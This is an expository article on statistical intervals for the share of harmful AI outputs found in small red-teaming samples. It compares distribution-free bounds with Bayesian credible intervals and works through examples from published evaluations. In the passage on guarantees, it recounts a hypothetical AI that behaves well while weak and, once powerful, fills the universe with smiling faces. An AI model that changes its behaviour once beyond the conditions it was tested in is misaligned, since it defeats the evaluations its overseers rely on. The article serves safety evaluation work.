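# Bounding the Share of Harmful AI Outputs from a Small Red-Teaming Sample: Distribution-Free and Bayesian Intervals

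## What is estimated, and two meanings of a 95% interval

Red teaming means probing an AI system for harmful behaviour, usually by giving it prompts that might draw such behaviour out and examining its responses. An evaluator can examine only a limited number of responses, while a deployed system may produce millions, so the harmful share in the sample will rarely match the system's long-run share. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval, which is a range of values for the long-run share with a percentage attached, most often 95%. Two schools of statistics interpret that percentage differently and disagree about how much an evaluator must assume to use it.

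In this example, an evaluator draws 200 outputs independently from one stated source. A human or automated judge gives each output a harm score, with higher scores meaning more harm. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator fixes a threshold, and an output counts as harmful if its score is above it. Four of the 200 outputs (2%) count as harmful. In a variant of the example, none does. In each case, the evaluator wants to know how large the true share of harmful outputs from the source could be.

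Real results can look much like this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's language model. On 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model's response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal.

### From harm scores to one number

Write t for the threshold, n for the sample size and k for the harmful count, the number of outputs that score above t. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives for each score x the probability F(x) that an output from the source scores at or below x. The harmful fraction p is the probability that an output scores above the threshold, so

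p = 1 − F(t).

The harmful fraction therefore depends only on the CDF's value at t, so how far above t the worst outputs score does not affect it.

The empirical CDF is the same curve computed from the sample. At each x, it equals the fraction of the n outputs that scored at or below x. In the example, it equals 196/200 = 0.98 at the threshold, so the estimate of p is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, which is k/n. In the variant, it equals 1 at the threshold, so the estimate of p is zero, which few people would trust after only 200 outputs.

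*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that works this way. A judge model scores each test conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed an unwanted behaviour, and the main figure is the share of conversations scoring 7 or more. On a whole-number scale, this is the share above t = 6. The published suites have 100 conversations each.

The quantity p is the rate at which a particular judge flags outputs. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, allow the judge to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and assume nothing about how it works inside, so p includes the judge's mistakes. For their best judge model, Gupta and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, which is good, but the rate of flagged outputs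 could still differ from the rate of harmful ones. An interval for p does not correct for that difference, even when the sample is large.

The source matters just as much. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and changing any of those four can change the rate for the same model. Nazeri and colleagues study a very narrow source, a single fixed prompt, where outputs vary only because the language model picks its words randomly. Most evaluators have a wider source in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance across the broader population of similar questions. The two can differ, and they call for different calculations.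 If an evaluator reports "2% harmful" without naming the source, readers can't tell which quantity the 2% estimates.

### Why the count is binomial

Independent draws are outputs sampled from one fixed source so that no draw affects another. Each such draw lands above the threshold with probability p and at or below it with probability 1 − p. Any particular sequence with k harmful outputs and n − k harmless ones then has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). There are C(n, k) such sequences, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the probability of exactly k harmful outputs is

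C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k).

This is the binomial distribution, which depends on the scores only through p. If one system scores only 1 or 10 and another spreads its scores smoothly over the whole scale, but both have p = 2%, the count has the same distribution for both.

For a given average rate of harm, differences between prompts also don't affect the distribution of the count, provided the evaluator picks a fresh prompt at random for every draw. Suppose half the prompts in the population never lead to harm and the other half lead to harm 4% of the time. Each draw then has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the count has the same distribution as for a system that produces harm 2% of the time on every prompt.

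Both conditions matter. If the evaluator looked at the scores first and set t at the highest of them, k would be zero in every sample, whatever the value of p. Red-teamers who adapt each prompt to the previous answer, or take several outputs from each prompt, no longer have independent draws.

For the running example the formula gives these probabilities:

| True harmful fraction p | Chance of 4 in 200 | Chance of 0 in 200 |
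|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 13.4% |
| 2% | 19.7% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.004% |

Frequentists and Bayesians both start from these numbers. A frequentist fixes p and reads along a row to see how the count would vary (the full table has a column for every count from 0 to 200). A Bayesian fixes the count that occurred and reads down its column to compare values of p.

### Coverage: a property of the procedure

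A confidence interval comes from a rule that assigns a lower limit L(k) and an upper limit U(k) to every possible count k. If the sampling were repeated many times with p unchanged, the count would vary, and the interval would vary with it. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains p. At a given p, it equals the sum of the binomial probabilities of every k for which L(k) ≤ p ≤ U(k).

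Coverage is honest if it is at least the stated level for all possible values of the unknowns. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes this requirement in its definition of a confidence interval. In *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026), "honest" likewise means that coverage holds uniformly over a class of processes that could have generated the data. For harm scores, the class is every possible distribution of scores. The distribution of the count depends only on p, so for a rule that uses only the count, it is enough to check each p between 0 and 1.

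The most familiar rule, the sample fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not always achieve 95% coverage. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples are approximately normal. The estimated standard error is the square root of (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n, which is zero when k is zero, so after 0 harmful outputs in 200 the interval is the single point 0%. If the true fraction p is 1%, this happens in 13.4% of samples of 200, so the rule's coverage at that p is at most 86.6%.

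Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated the same rule with 100 test items and found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. This milder figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the harm rates that concern evaluators are mostly near 0, where the rule performs worst. Honest coverage requires 95% intervals to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, so a good average is not enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares interval methods for small AI evaluations, therefore includes the lowest coverage in any single test setting among its measures.

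### Credibility: a belief after this sample

For a Bayesian, probability measures a person's degree of belief. The person starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values of p before the sample. After seeing k, they multiply the prior at each p by the binomial probability of k given that p, then rescale the result to total 1, which gives the posterior. *Intermediate Statistics* (Wasserman, 2019) defines a 95% credible interval as any interval to which the posterior assigns 95% probability. This interval is fixed once k is known and p is treated as uncertain, whereas a confidence interval varies from sample to sample and p is treated as fixed.

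A simple example shows how the prior affects the result. Suppose a developer is sure that p is either 1% or 5% and thinks the two equally likely. Four harmful outputs in 200 are about 5.2 times as probable under 1% as under 5%, so the developer's belief in the lower rate rises from 50% to 84%. A sceptic who initially gave the lower rate only a 10% chance ends at 37%. Their conclusions differ only because their priors do, whereas a confidence procedure would give both the same interval from this sample.

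*No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (Ritmeester, 2026) uses betting to explain what a belief is for. A person with 95% belief in a claim should accept any bet on it at better than the matching odds, so they should be willing to risk £19 to win anything more than £1.

Coverage does not justify such a bet on a particular interval. Suppose every system that a regulator audits has a harmful fraction of exactly 2%. About 1.8% of audits will find 0 harmful outputs in 200. If the interval for that result stops short of 2%, it will be wrong in every one of those audits, although the procedure may still have 95% coverage. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, give a more extreme example, a procedure that takes two observations of a continuous quantity and reports the entire number line if the first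 is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure has exactly 50% coverage, yet anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

Jerzy Neyman, who laid the foundations of confidence interval theory, considered whether the stated percentage is the probability that an already computed interval contains the true value. He wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative", as quoted by Morey and colleagues. The misreading persists. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had examined, including experienced and highly educated people.

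### Who needs which

A regulator who audits many systems has good reason to want coverage. If each of 1,000 audits yields a valid 95% interval, the expected number that miss the true value is at most 50, and companies and critics can accept that figure without sharing the regulator's opinions about any system. Wasserman (2008), in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, makes a similar argument from particle physics. Physicists produce intervals for quantities that later experiments will measure precisely, so someone can eventually count how many contain the true value, and 95% Bayesian intervals will not in general do so 95% of the time. The comparison is weaker for AI because a model may well be withdrawn before anyone measures its harmful fraction precisely. A regulator would then have to trust the mathematics and the sampling without being able to check how many intervals were right.

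For a developer deciding whether to release a particular system, however, knowing how often a procedure is right in the long run is of limited help. The developer usually knows something relevant, such as how earlier versions behaved, and a credible interval can use that knowledge through its prior. But outsiders with different priors need not accept the result, and they may suspect the company of choosing a convenient prior.

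An evaluator can also use both ideas. Gelman (2008), in *Rejoinder*, describes Bayesian statistics as making probability statements and frequentist statistics as evaluating them. On that view, an evaluator can compute a credible interval and then check how often such intervals would contain the true share.

### The question and three answers to it

Small samples are common in this field. Bowyer and colleagues observe that specialised, expensive benchmarks often have tens to hundreds of items per task, and the safety test suites that Kaur audits include ones with 250, 313, 400 and 520 prompts. But a model that chooses each token, or word fragment, from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible 100-token responses to a single prompt. Nobody can write down a considered belief about all of them. So the question is whether a sample in the low hundreds can give an interval with guaranteed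 coverage, or a belief that someone can act on, without a prior over everything the system might do.

Advocates of distribution-free methods say that a small sample can bound the harmful fraction without a prior, because Clopper-Pearson limits on that fraction and Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) bands around the whole CDF keep their coverage for every output distribution. Ritmeester holds that a usable belief needs a prior, but that someone who conditions on just the number of harmful outputs needs one only for the harmful fraction, such as a Beta distribution. Other Bayesians would model the system's behaviour in full because the count discards information about where the harm occurred. They would put a prior on the entire output distribution or on how harm varies from prompt to prompt.

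## The frequentist case: bounds that hold for any output distribution

Clopper-Pearson limits, which use only the harmful count, can be much tighter than those from the DKW band, which uses every score. After 0 harmful outputs in 200, the 95% upper limit on the harmful fraction is 1.5% by Clopper-Pearson and 8.7% by DKW.

### Clopper-Pearson limits

Write α for the error rate that the evaluator accepts, so that α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, contains every value of p that would make the observed count neither surprisingly low nor surprisingly high. Let X be the harmful count in n independent draws. The upper limit U is the value of p at which a count of k or fewer has probability α/2, and the lower limit L is the value at which a count of k or more has probability α/2:

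P(X ≤ k, if p = U) = α/2

P(X ≥ k, if p = L) = α/2.

If k is zero, L is 0, and if k equals n, U is 1.

Coverage is at least 1 − α because low counts become less likely as p rises. The upper limit falls below the true p only if the observed count is so low that, at the true p, a count that low or lower has probability under α/2. Such counts occur in less than a share α/2 of samples. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses p in at most a share α of samples. It usually misses less often, because counts are whole numbers and their tail probabilities rarely equal α/2 exactly.

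The Beta distribution gives both limits directly. Draw n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and count those below p. This count is binomial, and it is at most k exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest number is p or more. The j-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows the Beta distribution with parameters j and n + 1 − j, a fact that Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, use to build confidence bands for comparing language models. It follows that

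U = the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

L = the α/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

For 4 harmful outputs in 200, the 95% interval runs from 0.55% to 5.04%. If the true fraction were 5.04%, 2.5% of samples of this size would contain 4 or fewer harmful outputs.

An evaluator who cares only about how large p could be can put the whole error rate on the upper side, replacing α/2 with α. This one-sided limit is 4.5% for 4 in 200. For a count of zero it has a simple formula. The chance of no harmful outputs is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to α gives

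U = 1 − α^(1/n).

At n = 200 and α = 0.05, the limit is 1.49%. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/n, or 1.5% here, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The evaluator has to choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before seeing the count. Suppose the evaluator instead uses the rule of three when the count is zero and the two-sided interval otherwise. If the true fraction is 1.5%, a count of zero has probability 4.9% and gives a one-sided upper limit of 1.49%, just below the true fraction. A count of 8 or more has probability 1.1% and gives a lower limit above the true fraction. Coverage is therefore 94.0%, slightly less than the evaluator claims.

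### The DKW band

Write Fn for the empirical CDF. The DKW inequality concerns the largest vertical gap between it and the true CDF, over all scores x:

P( sup |Fn(x) − F(x)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Here "sup" means the largest value over all x (strictly, the smallest number that no gap exceeds). Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a bound of this form in 1956 without specifying the constant in front, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2.

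To turn the inequality into a band, set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for ε. Then exp(−2nε²) = α/2, so 2nε² = ln(2/α), and

ε = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − α, the true CDF stays within ε = √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of the empirical CDF everywhere. For n = 200 and α = 0.05, ε = √(3.689/400) = 0.096, so the true harmful fraction at the threshold is within 9.6 percentage points of its estimate. If 4 of 200 outputs are harmful, the estimate is 2%, the upper limit is 11.6%, and the lower limit is zero.

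A one-sided bound, which covers deviations in a single direction, is a little tighter. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) quotes this version from Massart. It drops the factor of 2, provided ε is at least √(ln 2 / (2n)). This means that the bound exp(−2nε²) is at most one half, so the condition is met at any confidence level of 50% or more. The half-width becomes √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), which is 8.7 points at n = 200. The upper limit is then 8.7% after a clean sample and 10.7% after 4 harmful outputs.

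One formula can serve for every possible distribution of scores because the gap between the empirical and true CDFs depends on the order of the scores, not their spacing. As Bates and Ganguly explain, stretching or compressing the score axis moves both curves together and leaves the vertical distance between them unchanged. Any score can be generated by drawing a uniform number u between 0 and 1 and taking the smallest x with F(x) ≥ u. A score is then at or below x exactly when its u is at or below F(x), so the gap at x equals the gap between the empirical and true CDFs of the uniform numbers at the point F(x). If F is continuous, F(x) passes through every value between 0 and 1, so the largest gap has the same distribution as for uniform numbers.

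The band is still valid when scores are tied, but it is wider than necessary. If a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, F(x) takes at most ten values, so the maximum runs over fewer points and can't be larger than in the uniform case.

### Why the two limits differ so much

The DKW band has the same half-width everywhere, but the sampling error varies. The standard deviation of the empirical CDF at x is √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). At n = 200, this is 3.5 percentage points where F(x) is 50% and 1.0 point where F(x) is 98%. The band's half-width of 9.6 points is therefore 2.7 standard deviations in the middle of the distribution and 9.7 near the top, the region that matters for rare harms. Clopper-Pearson limits are computed directly from binomial probabilities, so they are tighter where the sampling error is smaller.

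The difference grows when the evaluator wants a tighter limit. To bound p at 1% after a clean sample, Clopper-Pearson requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 draws. One-sided DKW requires √(ln 20/(2n)) ≤ 0.01, which takes 14,979. Halving the limit doubles the number of draws for Clopper-Pearson and quadruples it for DKW.

Lourie and colleagues describe a version of the fixed-width band based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the exact distribution of the largest gap for continuous scores. At n = 200, this narrows the half-width by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

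### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

A Clopper-Pearson limit assumes that the evaluator fixed the threshold in advance. Suppose a developer computes one-sided limits at all nine useful thresholds on a 1-to-10 scale, then reports the one that makes the best case for release. Each limit can be too low in up to 5% of samples. The developer is more likely to choose a threshold at which the sample happened to contain unusually few harmful outputs, so the reported limit may be too low in more than 5% of samples.

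The DKW band is valid at whatever score the developer chooses, for whatever reason, because in 95% of samples it contains the true CDF at every score. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla apply the same argument to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers intended to contain the right one with a stated probability. An analyst who finds the 95% sets too large can switch to 80% after looking at them and still have a valid guarantee.

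This freedom matters for harm scores because people disagree about which scores count as harmful. A regulator might count scores of 5 and above where the developer counted 7 and above, and both can read their limits from one published band. However, the guarantee covers only the choice of threshold. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions after reading the outputs, the new scores have a different CDF, and the old band does not apply to them.

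A Clopper-Pearson limit can remain valid even when the evaluator chooses the threshold t from the data. If the evaluator always sets t at the highest observed score, the count above t is no longer binomial. But for continuous scores, the share of outputs scoring above the sample maximum follows a Beta(1, n) distribution and exceeds 1 − α^(1/n) with probability exactly α, so the one-sided limit of 1.49% keeps its 95% coverage. The same is true for any rank fixed beforehand, such as the fifth-highest score. The limit can lose coverage when the evaluator picks whichever threshold gives the most favourable result.

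### Quantiles and tail averages

A band around the whole CDF also bounds other quantities, such as quantiles. A quantile is the score that a given share of outputs do not exceed. With 200 outputs and the one-sided half-width of 8.7 points, the 90% quantile is at most the score at rank 198, the third-highest in the sample. For the 95% quantile, DKW gives no upper bound below the top of the scale, because 95% plus 8.7% is more than 100%. The Beta argument does give one, since with 95% confidence the highest of the 200 scores is at or above even the 98.5% quantile.

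Another is the tail average, called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) in finance, which is the mean score of, say, the worst tenth of outputs. To bound it, an evaluator assumes the worst CDF that the band allows. Suppose that all 200 sampled outputs get the best score, 1 on the 1-to-10 scale. The DKW band still allows 8.7% of all outputs to score 10. These would make up most of the worst tenth, so the bound on its mean is 8.8, close to the maximum despite the perfect sample. The calculation also needs a known maximum score, because otherwise even a small unseen share of outputs could make the average arbitrarily large.

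*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the true CDF lies inside the confidence band, every bound on a quantile or tail average derived from that band is correct. An evaluator can therefore report many of these bounds without dividing the error rate among them.

### Bands that narrow near the ends

Statisticians have long known how to remove the waste at the extremes. For continuous scores, the value of F at the i-th smallest score follows the Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, so a lower quantile of that distribution is a lower limit on the CDF at that score. Because the CDF never decreases, the limit also holds from there until the next observed score. If k of the n outputs score above t, the resulting upper limit on p is exactly the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for k out of n. A band therefore needs only a stricter error rate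 at each score, chosen so that all the limits hold together with probability 1 − α.

Dividing α by n is always strict enough, because the chance that any of n limits fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. At n = 200, each limit has an error rate of 0.00025, and a clean sample gives an upper limit of 4.1% on the share of outputs above the highest score. This is less than half the DKW figure, and it also holds at every threshold. Neighbouring limits tend to fail together, so the division is stricter than necessary. Lourie and colleagues find a less strict common rate by simulation. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computes such a rate for a band of this kind derived from the Berk-Jones statistic.

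On a 1-to-10 scale the correction is smaller still. There are only nine thresholds to protect, so dividing α by nine suffices. The table compares one-sided 95% upper limits on the harmful fraction at n = 200:

| Method | Thresholds covered | 0 in 200 | 4 in 200 | 100 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | One, fixed in advance | 1.5% | 4.5% | 56% |
| Clopper-Pearson with α/9 | All nine on a 1-to-10 scale | 2.6% | 6.1% | 59% |
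| Clopper-Pearson with α/200 | Every possible threshold | 4.1% | 8.0% | 62% |
| DKW | Every possible threshold | 8.7% | 10.7% | 59% |

DKW gives tighter bounds than the α/200 band in the middle of the distribution but much looser ones at the end that matters for rare harm. In the table, the freedom to choose the threshold later accounts for at most 2.6 of the 7.2 points between 1.5% and DKW's 8.7%, and the band's fixed width accounts for the rest. Bates and Ganguly compare DKW with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages that gives the same expression at a single fixed threshold, so an evaluator who used Hoeffding for one threshold would also get 8.7%. For the clean sample in which every output scores 1, the nine corrected limits bound the mean of the worst tenth at 3.3, compared with 8.8 from DKW.

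Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands*, describe a more refined band by Lutz Dümbgen and Jon Wellner. It replaces the plain gap between the curves with a measure of how surprising the empirical value a would be if the true value were b:

K(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The Berk-Jones statistic is the largest value of n·K(Fn(x), F(x)) over all x, and the band consists of every CDF that keeps it below a critical value c. Above the highest observed score, Fn(x) is 1 and K is −ln F(x), so with p = 1 − F(x) the condition becomes −n ln(1 − p) ≤ c, or p ≤ 1 − exp(−c/n). This is the zero-count limit again, with c in place of ln(1/α), and it shrinks roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Dümbgen and Wellner subtract an allowance from n·K that is larger near the ends, where n·K tends to reach higher values,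 to keep the extremes from making the band too wide in the middle.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that the band's width is of order 1/√n at worst, as for DKW, and of order (ln ln n)/n at the extremes. The critical value comes from simulating uniform random numbers, so the band takes more computing than DKW, but it needs no further assumptions. Ties again make it conservative. For small samples and rare harms, there is little reason to prefer DKW to one of these bands, except that anyone can compute DKW with a pocket calculator.

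### Uses on AI systems

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) apply Clopper-Pearson limits to prompts instead of outputs. Their verifier, also called BEAVER, uses a language model's next-word probabilities to explore the likeliest responses to a prompt first. It adds up the probability of responses that break a rule and, separately, of those that comply. These totals give bounds on the chance of a violation with no sampling error. The researchers call a prompt risky if this chance exceeds 10%. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection of requests, each combined with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. They then counted the prompts that BEAVER certified as risky.

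On the toxicity task, Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 of the 300 prompts, giving a 95% interval of 13.8% to 22.8%. Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281, giving 90.3% to 96.1%. These intervals are far apart, so 300 prompts were more than enough to distinguish the two models. On a privacy task, which forbade revealing real email addresses, the intervals for all five tested models overlapped, and each model was risky on at least 42% of the prompt distribution.

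BEAVER left some prompts undecided because its bounds were still too wide, and the researchers counted these as not risky. The lower limits are still valid, but as they note, the upper limits bound only the share of prompts that BEAVER certifies as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 104 of the 300 prompts were undecided. Counting those as risky too raises the upper limit from 22.8% to about 58%, which then bounds the truly risky share.

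Budde and colleagues use DKW in statistical model checking, where engineers simulate a formal model of a system many times instead of analysing all its states. One of their examples has 17 billion states. From 100 simulations, they estimated the 30% quantile of its outcome as 10, with an interval of 9 to 11, and 1,000 simulations narrowed the interval to 10 to 11. The DKW formula does not include the number of states, which is why it attracts people who evaluate language models. But a fixed-width band performs best well away from the extremes, and that is where this quantile lies.

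*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses bands to limit a chatbot's worst outputs when choosing a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. The requirement was that, with 95% confidence, the 92.5% quantile of an automated toxicity score be at most 0.05. From 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 scored queries, the method picked the most helpful prompt whose upper bound met the requirement. That prompt stayed within the limit on held-out queries, but the prompt with the best helpfulness score overall did not. With a sample of 200, DKW could not have given a useful bound, because adding its 8.7% margin to 92.5% exceeds 100%. Choosing among prompts also requires a correction, because each prompt produces a different distribution of scores and a band covers only one.

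Zollo and colleagues also show how a bound can fail when the source of queries changes. They used ordinary queries to compute an upper bound of 0.00078 on median toxicity, but the median on red-team queries was 0.00083. A corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the measured value, and the correction required tens of thousands of unscored queries from the new source.

Chen and colleagues control the tail average of human toxicity ratings by adjusting a cut-off on a cheaper machine score. They used 60% of 10,000 prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to test it, and an existing classifier stood in for the human raters. They compared DKW, Berk-Jones and a direct estimate of the tail average that relies on a normal approximation. All three kept the tail average below its target. DKW was the most cautious and the direct method the least, so the direct method needed the fewest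 attempts to produce an acceptable response. But its guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. Relying on it is reasonable with 6,000 prompts, but with 200 the finite-sample guarantees of DKW and Berk-Jones are worth their wider bounds.

### The case for guarantees

*Deconstructing Larry Wasserman* (2013) quotes Wasserman as saying that the most pressing question in the foundations of statistics is how to reconcile the need for assumption-free methods with the need for methods that work in high dimensions. Bounding the harmful fraction p is an unusually favourable case in which both needs can be met, because the count of harmful outputs depends on the model's behaviour only through p. The number of possible responses doesn't affect the calculation, so 200 draws constrain p as tightly for the largest model as they would for a biased coin.

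Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that frequentist methods also make their assumptions more explicit. A typical frequentist result pairs an explicit assumption with an explicit guarantee. The Bayesian equivalent, in Steinhardt's account, assumes that the data were generated from the prior and guarantees performance at least as good as any other method's. Steinhardt objects that the behavior of a complicated prior can be very hard to understand and that the assumption is rarely true. Bayesian methods often work well anyway, which suggests to Steinhardt that they rely on a further, unstated assumption.

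In the running example, the frequentist bound assumes that the evaluator drew outputs independently from the stated source. An outsider can check this by inspecting how the evaluator collected them. Checking a prior over everything a model might do would be much harder.

Steinhardt's favourite example does not even assume independence. In online learning, a forecaster receives advice from many people before each of a series of horse races. One strategy guarantees that, after relatively few races, the forecaster will have done almost as well overall as the best adviser, even if there are a billion advisers and an adversary chooses the results. But the guarantee puts no limit on how badly the best adviser does, so it can't replace random sampling for bounding an absolute rate of harm.

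Gelman argues in *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019) that stating guarantees is fine as long as people recognise the assumptions beneath them. A "distribution-free" bound assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but it still depends on assumptions about how the evaluator drew the sample.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised this weakness in a comment on Steinhardt's essay. He imagined an AI that maximises smiles. While it is weak, it makes people happy, so every past observation looks good, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Nobody could foresee this from a guarantee based on past behaviour. Steinhardt replied that an agent of roughly human intelligence would be robust to such changes of context, and that nobody can rule out disaster without making some assumptions. On this view, a Bayesian only gives the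 problem a low prior probability and does not remove it.

Yudkowsky's objection is correct for a bound on the harmful fraction, but limited in scope. The bound applies to the source the evaluator sampled, and a system that behaves differently elsewhere has a different p there. A prior could extend the conclusion to new conditions, but the extension would depend on the prior, not on the 200 outputs.

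### A confidence level is not a belief

The main Bayesian objection is that a confidence level is not a degree of belief about the system under test. Wasserman accepts this, and *Against overly restrictive definitions* quotes his statement that frequentist inference "makes no pretense of representing anyone's beliefs".

Wasserman counters that a probability without coverage can badly mislead people. The statistician Donald Fraser wrote that treating a statement as a probability when it can fail to approximate confidence is misrepresentation, and Wasserman (2012) agreed completely. *Bayesian Flame* quotes an invented dialogue that illustrates Wasserman's argument from physics. In it, only 3% of thousands of 95% intervals turn out to contain the true values, and the Bayesian protests, "I guaranteed coherence not coverage!" Wasserman holds that even Bayesian methods need frequency guarantees,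 except in a few special cases.

A regulator can also use a guarantee to make a decision about a single system without forming a belief about that system. Suppose the regulator approves a system only if the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit from 200 outputs is below 2%. One harmful output gives a limit of about 2.4%, so a system passes only if none of the 200 outputs is harmful. A system with a true harmful fraction of 2% has a 1.8% chance of passing, and a worse system has a smaller chance. The regulator can state this before the test, without any opinion about the developer's honesty or the model's design.

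The regulator cannot state how many approved systems are bad without knowing, or assuming, how common each harmful fraction was among the applicants. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants have a harmful fraction of 2% and the other 100 have one of 0.5%. About 16 of the worse systems will pass, along with about 37 of the better ones, because even a system at 0.5% produces a clean sample only 37% of the time. About 30% of the approved systems then have the higher rate, although each of those had less than a 2% chance of approval. If the numbers of applicants were reversed, that share would be about 0.5%, even though the test and its guarantee would be the same.

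## The Bayesian case for a prior on the harmful fraction alone

A Bayesian who does not know how common each harmful fraction is among the applicants uses a prior over the harmful fraction p instead. This prior is a belief about one number between 0 and 1, and updating it on a count of harmful outputs takes only addition. Because an AI system has many other properties, it is less obvious that a belief about p alone can be enough.

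### The Beta-binomial update

The Beta distribution with positive parameters a and b has a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1).

Its mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean it becomes narrower as a + b grows. The binomial probability of k harmful outputs in n independent draws is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, which gives

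p^(a + k − 1) · (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1).

The posterior has the same form as the Beta(a, b) prior, with the harmful count k added to a and the harmless count n − k added to b, giving Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The evaluator can therefore treat the prior as a record of a + b earlier outputs, of which a were harmful. The posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), is an average of the prior mean and the sample fraction, weighted by a + b and n respectively.

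Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this update to language models in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark and gave each prompt's refusal rate its own Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. In the running example of 200 outputs, each from a freshly drawn prompt, the evaluator needs only one prior, for the overall harmful fraction.

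### Three priors and the same 200 outputs

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives every value of p the same density. Someone who holds it thinks there is a 50% chance that more than half of the system's outputs are harmful, and only a 1% chance that fewer than 1% are, so the prior is less neutral than it may look.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, note that it is uniform on the scale arcsin(√p). On this scale, the sampling error is about the same size for every p, and the step from 0.1% to 1% is larger than the step from 50% to 50.9%, so the prior gives the first range more probability.

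An evaluator may also have results from an earlier system. Suppose that 2 of its 200 outputs were harmful. The simplest informed prior uses those counts directly, as Beta(2, 198), which has a mean of 1%. (An evaluator who started from the uniform prior and then saw those results would hold Beta(3, 199) instead.)

The table gives 95% credible intervals for the running example, with 2.5% of the belief beyond each end, and one-sided 95% upper limits for the variant with no harmful outputs. The last row repeats the Clopper-Pearson limits.

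| Prior | Prior belief that p is below 1% | Interval after 4 in 200 | Upper limit after 0 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 0.81% to 5.02% | 1.48% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.4% | 0.68% to 4.68% | 0.95% |
| Earlier system, Beta(2, 198) | 59% | 0.55% to 2.90% | 1.18% |
| None (Clopper-Pearson) | n/a | 0.55% to 5.04% | 1.49% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give similar limits after 4 harmful outputs, but after a clean sample the uniform limit is about one and a half times the Jeffreys limit. A clean sample can't distinguish a harmful fraction of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, so the prior largely determines how much probability each gets. The Jeffreys prior has a very high density near zero, and its limit is even lower than the one from Beta(2, 198), the prior based on the earlier system. Beta(2, 198) has zero density at p = 0, which makes sense because the earlier system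 did produce harmful outputs.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Jeffreys interval or the similar Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer. They judged intervals by coverage and length rather than as statements of belief.

### How close the uniform prior comes to Clopper-Pearson

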